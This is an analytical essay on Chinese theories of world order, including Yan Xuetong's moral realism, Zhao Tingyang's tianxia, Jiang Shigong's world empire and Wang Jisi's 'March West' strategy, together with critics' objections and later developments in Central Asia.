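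Yan's judgements suggest Larson has a point. In a 2016 interview, Yan said China's policy in the South China Sea was only meant to protect its interests, and that its earlier policies had not been forceful enough. Many people in Vietnam and the Philippines, which have rival claims there, would surely describe it differently. Asked whether a humane authority should impose sanctions on North Korea for testing a nuclear weapon, he called that a Western hegemonic idea and suggested that China and the United States guarantee North Korea's security if it disarmed. The proposal may be sensible, but in his book he lists punishing states that break international norms among the duties of a humane authority. Yan does admit that China, like every other major power, has damaged its credibility since the Second World War.

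Larson's second, more practical objection is that China can't easily win followers in East Asia by offering protection, because the United States already protects many of the states there. Yan observed in 2016 that Thailand and Singapore, which he described as longtime American allies, had moved much closer to China. In the book, however, he wrote that some South-East Asian states side with China on economic issues and with the United States on security. That supports Larson, since security is what Yan wants China to provide. The neighbours most likely to accept Chinese protection are those already on bad terms with Washington, and Yan concedes that alliances with them carry a risk of war.

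Larson expects the problem to get worse if competition over technology turns into a new Cold War, because China would then find it harder to gain followers. She suggests that the two powers divide status, each accepting that the other ranks first in certain areas. The China Books Review writer thinks many countries would stay with the United States even if China became stronger or better behaved, because their people identify more with America. The writer cites Hollywood's worldwide appeal, which is thin evidence. Governments that fear invasion probably care more about who will defend them.

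Yan says himself that he treats morality only as a means to an end, which some readers may object to. He argues that morality should influence how a state pursues its interests, while the state's material strength determines what those interests are. He writes that even the creation of moral norms comes from enlightened self-interest. He sees this as an advantage because it gives leaders a reason to behave well even if they aren't saints. They can expect to lose allies later if they break a promise.

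This reasoning works better for small temptations than for large ones. Suppose China has guaranteed a neighbour's border, and a stronger power attacks. If honouring the guarantee would harm China more than losing trust would, a leader who values morality only for its benefits has a reason to abandon the neighbour. The neighbour can foresee this and may hesitate to rely on China. Every alliance has this problem, including America's, but it matters more for a theory in which trust is the main source of strength.

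Yan does least to answer the objection about China's conduct at home, because he largely accepts it. He wrote in 2019 that China was unlikely to embrace humane authority in the foreseeable future, partly because its government pursued different values at home and abroad. The China Books Review writer saw further, implied warnings in the book. Yan remarked that leaders who stay in power long often become more impulsive and less aware of risk, and he finished the book two months after China removed the limit on presidential terms. He named Vladimir Putin as an example but not Xi Jinping, so the allusion to Xi is the reviewer's inference, though a reasonable one.

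Yan placed his hopes in Chinese millennials, who had learned foreign languages as children and were, he thought, politically open and individualistic. This is a weak basis for a forecast. China's top leaders are usually in their sixties, so few people born in the 1980s or later will reach the highest offices before the 2040s. The Party also decides who rises, and it may not choose the most open-minded. Yan's argument about leading by example is more immediately useful because it gives a Chinese scholar a patriotic reason to ask for better government.

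### What theorists made of it in 2024

Foreign scholars discussed Yan's theory at greater length in a symposium on Chinese theory that the Chinese Journal of International Politics published in 2024. The symposium grew out of an online workshop in April 2021, as Lu, Ren and colleagues explain in *Forum*. The contributors discussed moral realism alongside the relational theory of Qin Yaqing, who had disagreed with Yan about Xi's change of policy, and a theory of symbiosis from scholars in Shanghai. The journal belongs to Tsinghua's Institute of International Relations, where Yan works, but the organisers invited critics, some of whom doubted that a single "Chinese School" existed or should exist.

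Barry Buzan, a British theorist at the London School of Economics, worried about Sino-centrism. He cited the strategist Edward Luttwak, who argued that Chinese political thought is badly suited to relations between formally equal states. Much of it dates from before the Qin unification, when China was almost an international system in itself and its states shared one culture. Yan's use of Xunzi is open to this criticism. Xunzi wanted a sage king to win over rulers who knew the same rites and had similar ideas of good conduct, while a modern leader has to earn the trust of Indonesians, Nigerians and Brazilians.

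Yan replies in his book that relations between states have not changed fundamentally, and that Guan Zhong, a chief minister of the seventh century BC, would understand today's power struggles. He also cites psychologists who found that people in all cultures value care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. But people who share these values can rank them very differently. For example, a government that puts loyalty first will excuse its ally's invasion of a neighbour, while one that puts fairness first will condemn it.

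Buzan also warned theorists against presenting China as a naturally peaceful civilisation, given the immense violence of its civil wars. This criticism applies less to Yan than to some of his colleagues, since his examples of tyranny and aggression include Chinese rulers from the first Qin emperor to Mao during the Cultural Revolution. Buzan considers it legitimate for scholars to advise a ruler or to tell the ruler unwelcome truths, but thinks the two roles sometimes conflict. Yan does both in one book, advising the government on how to overtake the United States and telling it that its refusal of alliances and its domestic politics are obstacles.

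### What has changed in Yan's recent writing

Yan still thinks that nobody will lead the world for now. In the 2018 podcast he spoke of the need for a framework for joint leadership by China and the United States, although his book dismissed the prospect as unrealistic. In New Delhi in February 2026 he rejected a "G-2" and said that the world was heading for a "G-0" without clear leadership, according to StratNews Global's *G-2 Not Feasible, G-0 Era Coming, Says Chinese Expert* (2026). He remains optimistic about East Asia, and Orange Wang's *Why East Asia could be the new centre for peace* (2026) quotes him as saying that the foundations of peace there "are stronger than those in Europe".

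On alliances, Yan now sounds as if he is predicting policy more than advocating it. In April 2026 he and his Tsinghua colleague Sun Xuefeng described the government's aims in *The Desired Global Order from Beijing's Perspective*, a commentary for the Singapore research institute RSIS. They wrote that Beijing wants a security order without military alliances and does not intend to replace Washington as global leader in the foreseeable future, because the gap in material strength is too large. They were explaining official thinking, so the essay does not show that Yan has changed his mind. But the official reasoning conflicts with his theory, moral realism, on two points. The theory is supposed to explain how a state can overtake a materially stronger rival. It also relies on moral rules that all states share, whereas Beijing, by Yan and Sun's account, denies that universal values have ever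 existed.

Yan's bigger change of view is about credibility. In 2019 he wrote that the number of a state's allies was a common measure of its credibility, and that non-alignment was damaging China's. Jia (2026), in *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong*, translated Yan's summary of one of the main arguments in his latest book, which looks ahead to 2035. Yan now thinks that American credibility may fall below China's by then, even though China may still have no allies. He argues that other governments learned from Trump's re-election that leaders like him can return, so they will no longer count on any American policy lasting more than four years. He expects them to find China's policies steadier, whatever they think of those policies.

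Yan expects this to bring China political and economic influence comparable to America's, but he thinks China may remain weaker in security affairs because it lacks allies. He expects Brazil and Russia to side with China on the whole, France and Germany to hedge, and Japan, India and Britain to keep leaning towards the United States. Japan would do so because it puts military protection ahead of trade, which is also why Larson doubted that China could recruit followers in East Asia.

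Most of the predicted change comes from the United States becoming less reliable, so China could move ahead without adopting much of Yan's earlier advice. Steady policy is also a lower standard than the one he set in 2019, because tyrannies are also consistent in his classification. A government that presses the same territorial claim every year is predictable, and its neighbours may fear it more for that reason.

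## Would a Chinese-led order differ from hegemony?

Yan Xuetong's humane authority is still one strong state that rewards followers and punishes rule-breakers. Some Chinese thinkers have larger ambitions. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at CASS, wants a single political order for the whole world to replace the system of separate states. Liu Mingfu, an army officer, wants China to overtake the United States as the leading power. Jiang Shigong, a law professor at Peking University, thinks a world empire already exists and that its Western design is failing. Their critics, several of them Chinese, doubt that weaker countries would be any freer under a Chinese design.

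### Zhao Tingyang's tianxia system

Zhao published his theory as a Chinese book in 2005 and presented it in English a year later in *Rethinking Empire from a Chinese Concept 'All-under-Heaven' (Tian-xia, 天下)* (Zhao, 2006). He objects to the political units Western theorists use. They begin with individuals, who form nations, which then form international bodies. The Chinese tradition, he writes, moves from families to states to tianxia, so the world is the largest political unit and a state is only a part of it.

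Tianxia has three meanings for Zhao: all the land on earth, the hearts of all its people, and an institution that governs the world. People today share the land but have no such institution, and nobody has won everyone's support, so he calls the present world a "non-world". In his view, the United Nations is not such an institution because it is a market where states bargain over their own interests and a superpower can ignore the result. He thinks the European Union is closer to an enlarged state that competes with other regions.

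Nobody would be outside Zhao's system. He models it on the family, whose members quarrel but do not become foreigners. In his later book *All under Heaven*, he again rejects any division into insiders and outsiders or friends and enemies. People would still differ, but no government could aim to destroy those who were different or treat a distant drought or civil war as somebody else's problem.

Order would come from managing relations. Zhao rewrites the golden rule to start from the other person's wishes: do not do to others what *they* would not want. A country that thinks elections are good should therefore hold them and let others copy it, but not press them on a neighbour. The rule is less helpful when a neighbour's rulers and citizens want different things.

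His historical model is the Zhou dynasty, which overthrew the Shang in the eleventh century BC. The Zhou were a small people who suddenly had to govern many larger ones. According to the Asian Review of Books' review of Zhao's *Redefining a Philosophy for World Governance*, the Duke of Zhou solved this by making membership more rewarding than staying outside and by making the states depend on one another. In the 2006 paper, Zhao says the member states kept their own armies, economies and cultures. The centre decided which rulers were legitimate, but did not interfere unless one state made war on another. After the Qin unification of 221 BC, foreign countries chose whether to send tribute, and the emperor gave them back more than they brought.

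Zhao is vague about who would run a modern version. The China Story's *Tianxia 天下* explains that his world institution would be the highest political authority on earth, without hegemony in any form. The 2006 paper leaves the role open to any nation that knows best how to make all peoples happy. Zhao doubts that elections show whether people agree, because money and the media distort them. He prefers careful observation of whom people choose to follow, and thinks an elite usually knows better than most people what is good for them. But if the rulers do the observing, they can easily mistake obedience for consent.

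### What historians and other critics object to

Zhao admits that the empire he describes never really existed and every dynasty fell short of it. He still credits the tianxia pattern with long periods of peace. He also cites the Mongol and Manchu dynasties as proof that any nation could hold the mandate to rule, although both took China by conquest.

The historian Ge Zhaoguang of Fudan University made the fullest objection of this kind in a 2015 essay. He argued that the tianxia in the historical record always had an inside and an outside, and that it set Chinese above barbarians and superiors above inferiors. Dynasties extended and defended it by war as well as by ritual. Ming armies, for example, occupied Vietnam for two decades from 1407, and in the 1750s the Qing destroyed the Dzungars, a Mongol people on its western frontier. Rolland (2020), in *China's Vision for a New World Order*,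 cites the Singapore historian Wang Gungwu's description of the tribute system as a hard core of force inside a soft pulp of virtue. The Chinese historian Yang Nianqun compared the old concepts and likewise concluded that tianxia chiefly concerned how a centre governed its margins.

Zhao can reply that he is defending an ideal, and that rulers' failure to live up to it does not refute it. That is fair, but he then loses his best evidence, because the dynasties' long periods of peace cannot show that tianxia works if the dynasties did not practise it.

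William Callahan, an American political scientist, asked in the title of a 2008 article whether such Chinese visions were post-hegemonic or a new hegemony, and he leaned towards the latter. In his reading, Zhao's system would include outsiders but give them a lower rank and expect them to change. Zhao does say that politics should turn enemies into friends and "transform" the bad into the good. He also says that people should learn values by choice, not have them imposed, so his theory does not justify forced conversion. The danger is in how it treats dissent, because Zhao calls damage to harmony the first political mistake, and a people that wanted to be left alone could seem to be making it.

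Xu Jilin, a Shanghai historian, has tried to rescue tianxia by removing the features that Ge and Callahan dislike. Xu's *The New Tianxia* (2018) explains that the older concept combined an ideal of civilisation with a map of the world centred on China's central plains. His new tianxia would have no centre and no ranks, and would rest on values that all civilisations share. But Corvinák's *Chinese Political Thought Between Nation and World* (2023) quotes him as saying that China bears Hegel's "world spirit" and must take responsibility for the world. Other nations might reasonably ask why that task falls to China if the new order has no centre.

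This philosophy does not bind the Chinese government. China Books Review's *All Under Heaven* (2025) concludes that the state cares less about the content of tianxia than about using it to make the American-led order look selfish and chaotic. If so, officials can borrow Zhao's criticism of the United States and ignore what his theory would require of China, including putting the world's interests ahead of any single state's.

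### Liu Mingfu's case for coming first

Liu Mingfu was a senior colonel teaching at the National Defence University when he published *The China Dream* in 2010. He argued that China's great goal for the century should be to become the world's leading power. He thought it needed military strength to match its economy because the United States would try to hold it back, and he expected a contest more like a marathon than a boxing match. He claimed that Chinese leadership would bring peace and harmony, in contrast to what he saw as America's constant wars.

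Readers disagree about how aggressive this is, as the title of Horesh's (2015) review, *War Monger or Judicious Realist*, suggests. China-US Focus reports that Americans have commonly portrayed Liu as a vulgar hawk, and that one reviewer said he wanted China to dominate the world and revive a warrior culture. The same writer noticed that in December 2012 Xi Jinping spoke of a dream of a strong nation and a strong military in words close to Liu's. The resemblance means that Liu's language, which had embarrassed people in 2010, had become respectable. It does not show that Xi took the idea from the book, and national revival was already an official theme.

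Liu's goal is for China to rank first, which does not settle how it would treat weaker countries. A state with the largest economy and navy could still let a small neighbour refuse a base or a trade agreement. Liu says China would allow this, but his assurance rests on his confidence in China's character, and the neighbours would have no way to enforce it.

### Jiang Shigong's world empire

In *The Logic of Ultra-Large Political Entity*, an essay for a Beijing journal, Jiang Shigong (2019) argues that empire is the normal form of politics, and he makes no promises about China's character. He uses "empire" descriptively to mean a very large political body that holds diverse peoples in a stable order and tries to spread its own form. The world legally has nearly 200 sovereign states, but Jiang asks how many are fully sovereign in practice. The constitutions of Germany and Japan reflect their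 defeat in war, NATO and the European Union bind their members, and the United States applies its own laws abroad through sanctions.

He divides history into three kinds of empire:

- Regional civilisational empires, such as the Chinese, Indian and Islamic ones, held fairly stable territories in Eurasia for thousands of years.
- European colonial empires spread across the globe, with republican government at home and despotism in the colonies.
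- A "world empire", begun by Britain and completed by the United States, rules without colonies by controlling technology, money and trade.

Jiang argues that American sanctions work because every country already belongs to the world empire. He sees China's rivalry with the United States as a contest within that empire and compares it to a struggle over where the capital will be. He thinks the contest could move power to a new centre or break up the system, but he rules out a return to separate regional civilisations.

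Jiang thinks the first version of the world empire cannot solve three problems: growing inequality, which he blames on economic liberalisation; failing states, which he blames on political liberalisation; and moral emptiness, which he blames on cultural liberalisation. In his view, whichever civilisation solves them can draw up the second version. He says China should revive its own traditions and patiently absorb the skills the West used to build a world empire.

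Some summaries make the essay bolder than it is. *Jiang Shigong on Empire* (2019), published by Reading the China Dream, says the essay suggests that China will fill the vacuum left by the American and Soviet empires, and Corvinák reads it as prophesying a China-centred "world empire 2.0". Jiang wrote that the opening exists for every civilisation. Still, his advice that China study how others built a world empire would be odd if China had no interest in leading one. The research also had Party backing, since Jiang wrote the essay for a project of the Central Institute of Socialism, a school for the Party's work with non-members.

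His later writing presents a gentler China. The abstract of an article he published in 2022 says the regional empires practised the kingly way until the world empire replaced it with hegemonic politics. (Jin Canrong also appealed to the kingly way in 2026.) In *World Empire and the Return of Civilization*, a talk at Fudan in June 2023, Jiang said that China would not take back territories it had lost or rebuild the sphere of the old tribute system. He presented China as a defender of the United Nations and the system of sovereign states.

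This is hard to reconcile with Jiang's 2019 essay, where he called the United Nations a product of empire-building and treated sovereignty as an ideology that hides how power works. Either a Chinese-led order would also be an empire, or empire is not the universal rule he took it for. David Ownby, the historian who translated the Fudan talk, wishes Jiang would examine China as critically as he examines other countries.

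### What Nadège Rolland inferred

Zhao, Liu and Jiang speak only for themselves. Nadège Rolland, an analyst at the National Bureau of Asian Research in the United States, tried to work out what China's political elite as a whole wants. She drew on official statements, Chinese scholarship and private conversations with Chinese experts, including a workshop in Singapore in September 2019. Rolland found many complaints about the existing order and no explicit plan for a new one. She inferred that the elite would like a hegemony with three features:

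- It would be partial, because China would have a large sphere of influence, mostly in the developing world, without ruling everywhere.
- It would be loose, because China would not directly control foreign territories or governments.
- It would be malleable, because members could be near or far, democratic or authoritarian, provided they respected the primacy of Beijing's authority and interests.

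In a work Rolland cites, Xu Jin and Guo Chu describe how such an order might grow out of China's network of partnerships. Xu's list of myths had included the idea that China should not seek leadership. In their account, countries would join for the money, then widen their cooperation into politics and security, come to feel that they belonged together, and after a while "become accustomed" to China's leading role. Rolland also points to what partners have already done. Greece blocked a European Union statement on human rights in China in 2017, and in 2019 Belarus spoke at the United Nations for 54 countries in support of China's policies in Xinjiang.

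MERICS, which read articles from ten leading Chinese journals published between 2012 and 2018, found something similar in the way China organises its diplomacy. The summits between China and the countries of Central and Eastern Europe look multilateral, but China's foreign ministry runs them without an independent secretariat, and much of the business is done in separate meetings between China and each guest. MERICS connects this with the relational theory of Qin Yaqing, who holds that a state gains power by managing its circles of unequal relationships. The researcher chose ideas because they challenge mainstream theory, so the survey cannot show how many scholars think this way.

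Rolland acknowledges that she had no access to the leaders' thinking or to internal documents, and that many Chinese scholars no longer speak freely to foreigners. She later told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that outsiders could only sketch the order with "some degree of informed speculation". She treated a grant from the national social science fund as a sign that the system takes a scholar's ideas seriously. But she cites a French researcher's observation that scholars use Party language in their proposals to get those grants, which makes it hard to tell the elite's real wishes from language meant to win funding.

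A deeper problem is her explanation for the lack of a stated plan, which is that Chinese leaders cannot admit to ambitions of domination. That may be true, but it means her conclusion would be supported whether leaders declared such ambitions or said nothing about them, so any evidence against it has to come from elsewhere.

Drawing on interviews, Leonard (2026) reports in *A New World Order?* that Chinese thinkers seldom describe a China-led order in detail. They expect decades of disorder and mostly discuss how China can survive it. Chatham House (2025) also sees a defensive motive, because Chinese accounts of world order have reflected worry about American power since the 1990s, when Jiang Zemin complained of hegemony and bloc politics.

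The two readings sometimes rely on the same person. In Rolland's study, Wang Honggang of CICIR is a strategist who wants China to lead other countries "subtly" towards its own view of human rights. In Leonard's account, he warns of a ruthless struggle for survival and says that China's first task is to do a good job at home. He may well believe both, since a party that fears for its survival has a reason to want deferential neighbours. Rolland also thinks the Party's wish to stay in power drives the whole project. Leonard's findings are therefore stronger evidence against a worked-out plan for Chinese hegemony than against a preference for it.

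Rolland compared the result with the rings of the old tribute system, although she thought the word tianxia would confuse more than it explained. A follow-up brief from the National Bureau of Asian Research (2020) put less emphasis on deference and described the vision as one "where tianxia meets Leninism", meaning that China also uses penetration and subversion to expand its influence. Even a formally loose hegemony would not be loose in practice if it worked inside other countries' parties and media.

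### Can a weaker state refuse, or leave?

Whether a Chinese-led order would be *baquan* (hegemony) depends on how China treats weaker states that refuse its demands. A country that leaves a Chinese lending programme and gets no new loans has only given up a benefit, but if China then stops buying its fruit as well, China is punishing it.

Zhao's condition for a stable system, that joining must be worth more than staying outside, does not capture this difference. Suppose staying outside is worth 6 points to a country. China could offer membership worth 10, and the country would gladly join. China could instead offer membership worth 4 and impose penalties that reduce the value of staying outside to 2. Joining is the better choice in both cases, but in the second the country ends up worse off than if China had left it alone.

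Zhao says the tribute system was voluntary, but a country that wanted to leave a world order that includes everybody would have nowhere to go. Jiang says no country can leave the world empire, whoever runs it. Xu's version would pass the test if it really had no centre, because nobody would be able to punish a country for refusing. In the hegemony Rolland describes, partners can differ on most things but must defer to China on its main interests, so she would expect Beijing to punish refusal only on those.

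China's public offer to protect other countries from having to choose a side would also pass. In a 2022 article cited by Leonard, Chu Shulong of Tsinghua counted 167 countries that were refusing to be drawn into the Western camp, and he attributed their refusal to bad memories of the Cold War. Countries with those memories would presumably resent a Chinese camp too.

In several recent cases, China has penalised countries more heavily for defying it on Taiwan or the Party's reputation than for leaving its programmes, which is roughly what Rolland's theory predicts. Estonia and Latvia left China's summits with Central and Eastern Europe in 2022, and Italy left the Belt and Road in 2023, without any heavy penalty. Lithuania had left the summits in 2021, but it also let Taiwan open an office under its own name, and Lithuanian exporters then found that they could not get goods through Chinese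 customs. In 2020, Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, and China put duties on Australian barley and wine, officially because of unfair pricing.

The United States often fails the same test. It has kept an embargo on Cuba since the early 1960s, and Jiang is right that its sanctions work because other countries depend on the dollar. A Chinese order could therefore punish refusal and still be no worse than the American one, though Zhao and Xu hoped for something much better.

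The countries that left Chinese programmes with few consequences are also not very weak. Estonia, Latvia and Italy belong to the European Union and NATO, and have other lenders and markets. Laos owes about half of its foreign debt to China and has no comparable protector. If Laos refused Beijing something important and kept its loans and trade, that would be much better evidence against Rolland's argument than Italy's departure.

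## Why did Wang Jisi propose that China turn west?

In 2011, Wang Jisi doubted that China had a grand strategy. A year later, he took up the narrower question of where China could expand its influence without coming into conflict with the United States. In *"Marching West," the Rebalance of China's Geo-Strategy*, published in Global Times on 17 October 2012, Wang (2012) urged China to put more resources and diplomatic effort into Central Asia, South Asia and the Middle East, but he did not propose a new world order.

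### The quarrels in East Asia

The Obama administration was then winding down its wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and shifting its attention to East Asia, a policy it called the pivot or rebalance. It was also promoting the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that left China out. In September 2012, Japan's government bought three of the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims and calls the Diaoyu, from their private owner. Crowds protested in cities across China, and Chinese government ships began to patrol the surrounding waters more often. Wang's article came out five weeks after the purchase.

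Yun Sun of the Stimson Center wrote in *Westward Ho!* (2013) that Chinese officials believed Washington was strengthening its alliances to block China's rise, spoiling China's relations with South-East Asia, and using the trade agreement to stop China from leading the region's economic integration.

Other Chinese analysts also looked for ways to avoid the problem. In December 2012 Li Changjiu proposed an eight-character strategy: steady the east, strengthen the north, advance west, go south. He was less worried than Wang about the United States. China and the United States had traded more than $440 billion of goods the year before, and he expected Washington to keep combining containment with dialogue because neither country could do without the other's market.

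### Wang's reasoning

Wang thought that competition between China and the United States in East Asia was becoming zero-sum, with any gain for one side a loss for the other. If both kept pushing for influence in the same places, they could end up fighting. To China's west he saw no US-dominated order, no established economic bloc, and no prospect of an American-led alliance. Sun added that America's only true allies there were Israel and Saudi Arabia. That understates the American presence, since the US Navy runs its Fifth Fleet from Bahrain and the US Air Force has a large base in Qatar.

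China and the United States also wanted many of the same things to China's west, including a stable Afghanistan, less terrorism and a steady flow of oil. Wang saw this as a chance to bargain. He wrote that Washington was "desperate for China's assistance in stabilizing Afghanistan and Pakistan", so Chinese help there would put relations on a more equal footing.

The government had already begun to turn west. In September 2012 Zhou Yongkang, one of the Party's top leaders, visited Kabul and promised to help train, fund and equip the Afghan police. According to the Brookings commentary *March West*, no Chinese leader of his rank had been there since 1966.

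Wang's other reasons were domestic. According to figures cited by Sun, western China had 71 percent of the country's land in 2010 but only 27 percent of its people and 18.7 percent of its output. Since 2000 the government had been trying to close the gap with the coast. Wang argued that richer and more stable neighbours would make this easier. *China's Westward Strategy in Central Asia* (Lee Che-chuan, 2022), a paper for a Taiwanese defence institute, lists the opportunities Wang saw for particular provinces. Ningxia could make goods for Muslim customers abroad, Xinjiang could trade with Central Asia, Tibet with Nepal, and Yunnan with Myanmar. A "New Silk Road" of transport links would carry energy and raw materials into western China.

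According to Wang, China's trade with South and West Asia grew more than thirtyfold between 2001 and 2011, while its trade elsewhere grew sevenfold. Fast growth from a low base is weaker evidence than it looks, because trade with a region can grow faster than trade with any other for years and still be small.

Wang named three dangers: instability, rivalries within the region, and a reputation for plundering other countries' resources. A single copper mine could face all three. Militants might attack the road to it, a neighbouring government might resent the money going to its rival, and villagers might see ore shipped out but few new jobs. Wang recommended long-term planning, diplomatic balance, and more investment in knowledge of the region. He ended by saying that he was not asking for a "clear-cut foreign policy".

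### General Liu's march and Wang's

The Chinese general Liu Yazhou had argued for a westward strategy as early as 2004, with much more ambitious aims than Wang's. He urged China to "seize for the center of the world", by which he meant the Middle East. In Lee's summary, Liu regarded the west as a heartland from which China could advance. He thought China should develop Xinjiang and Tibet, befriend the countries of the Middle East, and contend for Central Asia with all its strength.

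In a passage translated by the China Media Project, Liu described Xinjiang in military terms, as a "strategic springboard" with overland routes to the Middle East and, through Pakistan, to the Indian Ocean and the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow sea route out of the Persian Gulf. He thought the west might even be his generation's destiny.

Wang thought China and the United States could work together in the region to China's west, and so had less reason to fight there, whereas Liu saw the region as a prize that China should win before others did. Wang could count it as a success if American and Chinese officials jointly trained an Afghan police force, but Liu would presumably want to know who controlled the roads afterwards.

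The Brookings commentary takes a more suspicious view of Wang, comparing his proposal to Mao's advice to retreat where the enemy advances and pursue where the enemy retreats. It concludes that his thinking was still zero-sum. The comparison fits the timing, since Wang wanted China to move in as American troops moved out, but it fits his Afghan policy poorly, because he wanted China to help the United States with what it was leaving behind, and Mao's advice did not include helping the enemy.

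Wang wanted to avoid a contest for leadership in East Asia, where China would face the United States and its allies together. He did not want China to give up influence, nor did he propose that it leave East Asia, where Taiwan, North Korea and the maritime disputes would have kept it busy anyway. Sun expected China to make some quiet concessions there, and cited its vote in January 2013 for tighter UN sanctions on North Korea.

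### China in the "middle"

In his next long essay, *North, South, East, and West — China is in the "Middle"* (2013), Wang argued that China should base its strategy on the whole of Asia, which made clear that March West was not a choice between east and west. He admitted that the main threats to China's territory came from the east, where its three largest trading partners, the United States, Japan and South Korea, also lay. He called it a paradox that the countries China feared most were also its best customers, and he argued that stable relations with them should be the core of China's eastern strategy.

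He still thought China had more room to manoeuvre in the west, and he now gave a better reason. Insecurity in East Asia came mainly from conflicts between states and competition among great powers. In Central, South and West Asia, it came more from poverty, ethnic and religious conflict, and terrorism within countries. Outside powers competed there too, but they had no reason to want the disorder and could cooperate against it.

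Wang thought China could not leave the Middle East alone, because disorder spreads. China had lost a great deal of money in Libya in 2011, and turmoil beyond the border could unsettle Xinjiang. Some Chinese readers might have preferred to stay out, since the worse the region's troubles became, the longer they would keep the United States from turning its full attention to China. Wang found this argument tempting but wrong. He wanted China to say more about Iran's nuclear programme, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and the war in Syria, and not just restate its principles. He also warned that China might one day have to protect its citizens in the region with military or paramilitary force.

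This version of the proposal gave sea routes as much weight as roads. American analysts had accused China of building a "string of pearls", a chain of friendly ports from the South China Sea to the Middle East, and the foreign ministry had denied it. Wang thought China should stop denying it and build the chain. In *China in the Middle*, a version for American readers, Wang (2015) specified naval and cargo supply bases "but not permanent military bases". That distinction is hard to maintain in practice. In 2017 China opened a base in Djibouti, on the Red Sea route, and officially called it a logistics facility, but has stationed troops there.

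Wang also placed China between the rich North and the poor South. Its economy was larger than those of Russia, India, Brazil and South Africa combined, it made 19.8 percent of the world's manufactured goods in 2010, and its population was ageing like Europe's. He expected it to join the developed countries by the middle of the century. He thought the government had already adjusted its language. Party congresses called for a new international order until 2002, but from 2005 the government wrote in official papers of encouraging the existing one to become fairer. Wang described China as a "builder" within the system rather than a "rebel".

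This explains why he saw no need for a fight over leadership. He wrote that China should not pursue "Asian hegemony", and in the same essay he said its long-term goal should be to become a global power "responsible for the whole world". He seems to have expected China to earn that position by supplying public goods, which would also give it political capital for settling disputes with its neighbours.

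In a 2015 article, Wang proposed the slogan "stabilize the East, march to the West" as the possible core of a strategy for China's entire periphery. He ended the article by warning against excessive nationalism and becoming intoxicated by success.

The wider strategy is easier to agree with than March West, but it is harder to use because it lacks the ranking of interests that Wang found missing in 2011. The 2013 essay recommends separate plans for nine regions without saying which should come first when money or attention runs short. An official choosing between a port in Pakistan and more patrol ships for the East China Sea would find support in it for either.

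### The case for the sea

Rear Admiral Yang Yi disagreed with both Liu and Wang. He thought China had to expand into the Pacific and Indian Oceans before it could call itself a global great power. He saw the west as at most a strategic backyard, where China should keep things stable and not try to advance.

In *Towards the "Land" or Towards the "Ocean"?*, published in a Hong Kong journal, Wu Zhengyu (2013) made a fuller case for the sea. Wu, who taught at Renmin University, was responding to a 2011 proposal by Gao Bai, a sociologist at Duke University, to build high-speed railways across Eurasia as a hedge against trouble at sea. Most of Wu's objections also apply to Wang's proposal.

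Wu argued that Washington worried less about the Chinese navy, which nobody expected to defeat the American navy on the open ocean in the foreseeable future, than about the chance that one power might dominate Europe or East Asia. That power could close the region to American trade and influence, then use its resources to challenge the United States everywhere. A China that also dominated Central Asia would look closer to doing this, so a march west would sharpen the rivalry it was meant to soften. Trade by sea reassured Washington because it tied China to an economic system that the United States led.

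He supported this with European history. Louis XIV and Kaiser Wilhelm II failed in their bids for sea power. Napoleon and Hitler expanded by land instead, and coalitions led by maritime powers defeated them too. The comparison is strained, because Napoleon and Hitler invaded their neighbours, while Gao wanted China to sell railways to its neighbours. But Wu's underlying point doesn't depend on the comparison. If Washington objects to the size of China's influence, it will object whether China extends that influence by sea or by land.

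He also worried about Russia, which he thought saw Central Asia much as the United States sees Latin America. China has a long coast and long land borders, and in Wu's account it had escaped pressure from both sides only twice since 1840, during its alliance with Moscow in the 1950s and after the Soviet Union broke up. Its turn to the sea depended on peaceful land borders. If China pushed into Central Asia, Russia might resist and even move closer to the United States. Wu also thought quarrels between two land powers were more dangerous than those across an ocean, because Russia could mass a million troops on China's border.

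Finally, he doubted that trade would bring political influence. In his view, East Asian countries relied on the United States for security because they depended on China's economy, and Central Asian governments would protect themselves in the same way.

Wu wanted good relations with Washington as much as Wang did. He advised China to build regional institutions that would bind China as well as its neighbours. He also advised it to let the United States take part, since the neighbours would not trust rules that only China guaranteed.

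### Central Asia since 2012

Some of these predictions can be checked against Lee's paper. Speaking in Kazakhstan in September 2013, Xi Jinping proposed a Silk Road Economic Belt. Lee thinks the plan absorbed many of Wang's ideas, and the Hong Kong columnist Lo, in *How a seminal paper in 2012 predicted our world today*, thinks Wang anticipated it. China's annual trade with the five Central Asian states grew from less than $1 billion in the 1990s to $30 billion by 2017, well ahead of Russia's $18.6 billion.

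Russia did resist, mostly within multilateral organisations. China and Russia founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation with four Central Asian states in 2001, chiefly to fight terrorism and separatism. China proposed a free-trade area within it in 2003, 2016 and 2018, without success, and other members rejected China's plans for a development bank. Beijing also set up groups that excluded Russia. One, formed in 2016, brings together senior military officers from China, Afghanistan, Pakistan and Tajikistan. Another, formed in 2020, brings together the foreign ministers of China and the five Central Asian states.

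But Russia did not turn to the United States, as Wu had feared it might. After it seized Crimea in 2014, Western sanctions left it needing Chinese money, and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 increased that need. That year Lee suggested two tests of whether Moscow was giving way: a railway from China through Kyrgyzstan to Uzbekistan, which Russia and Kazakhstan had long opposed, and a summit between Xi and the five Central Asian presidents. The presidents met Xi in Xi'an in 2023, and work on the railway began in December 2024. In September 2025 the Shanghai organisation's members also agreed to set up the bank. Wu was right about Russia's interests, but Vladimir Putin's wars took away most of Russia's means of defending them, which a Chinese strategist in 2012 could hardly have counted on.

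Central Asian reactions have varied more than Wu expected. Kazakhs demonstrated in 2016 against a land reform that they feared would let Chinese tenants take over farmland, and in 2019 against reported plans for 55 Chinese factories. China's share of foreign investment in Kazakhstan fell from 9.3 percent to 4.7 percent between 2013 and 2020. In Uzbekistan, China's share rose, reaching more than a quarter by 2019.

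Wang's fear that people would accuse China of plunder has proved justified. A Chinese company that renovated a power plant in Tajikistan's capital received rights to a gold mine in return. Kyrgyzstan bought $2.9 billion of goods from China in 2020 and sold it only $35 million worth. *A March West*, a briefing on the region, notes that a new generation has protested over land, resources and environmental damage, and rejects the common view that hostility to China there is just a leftover of Soviet propaganda.

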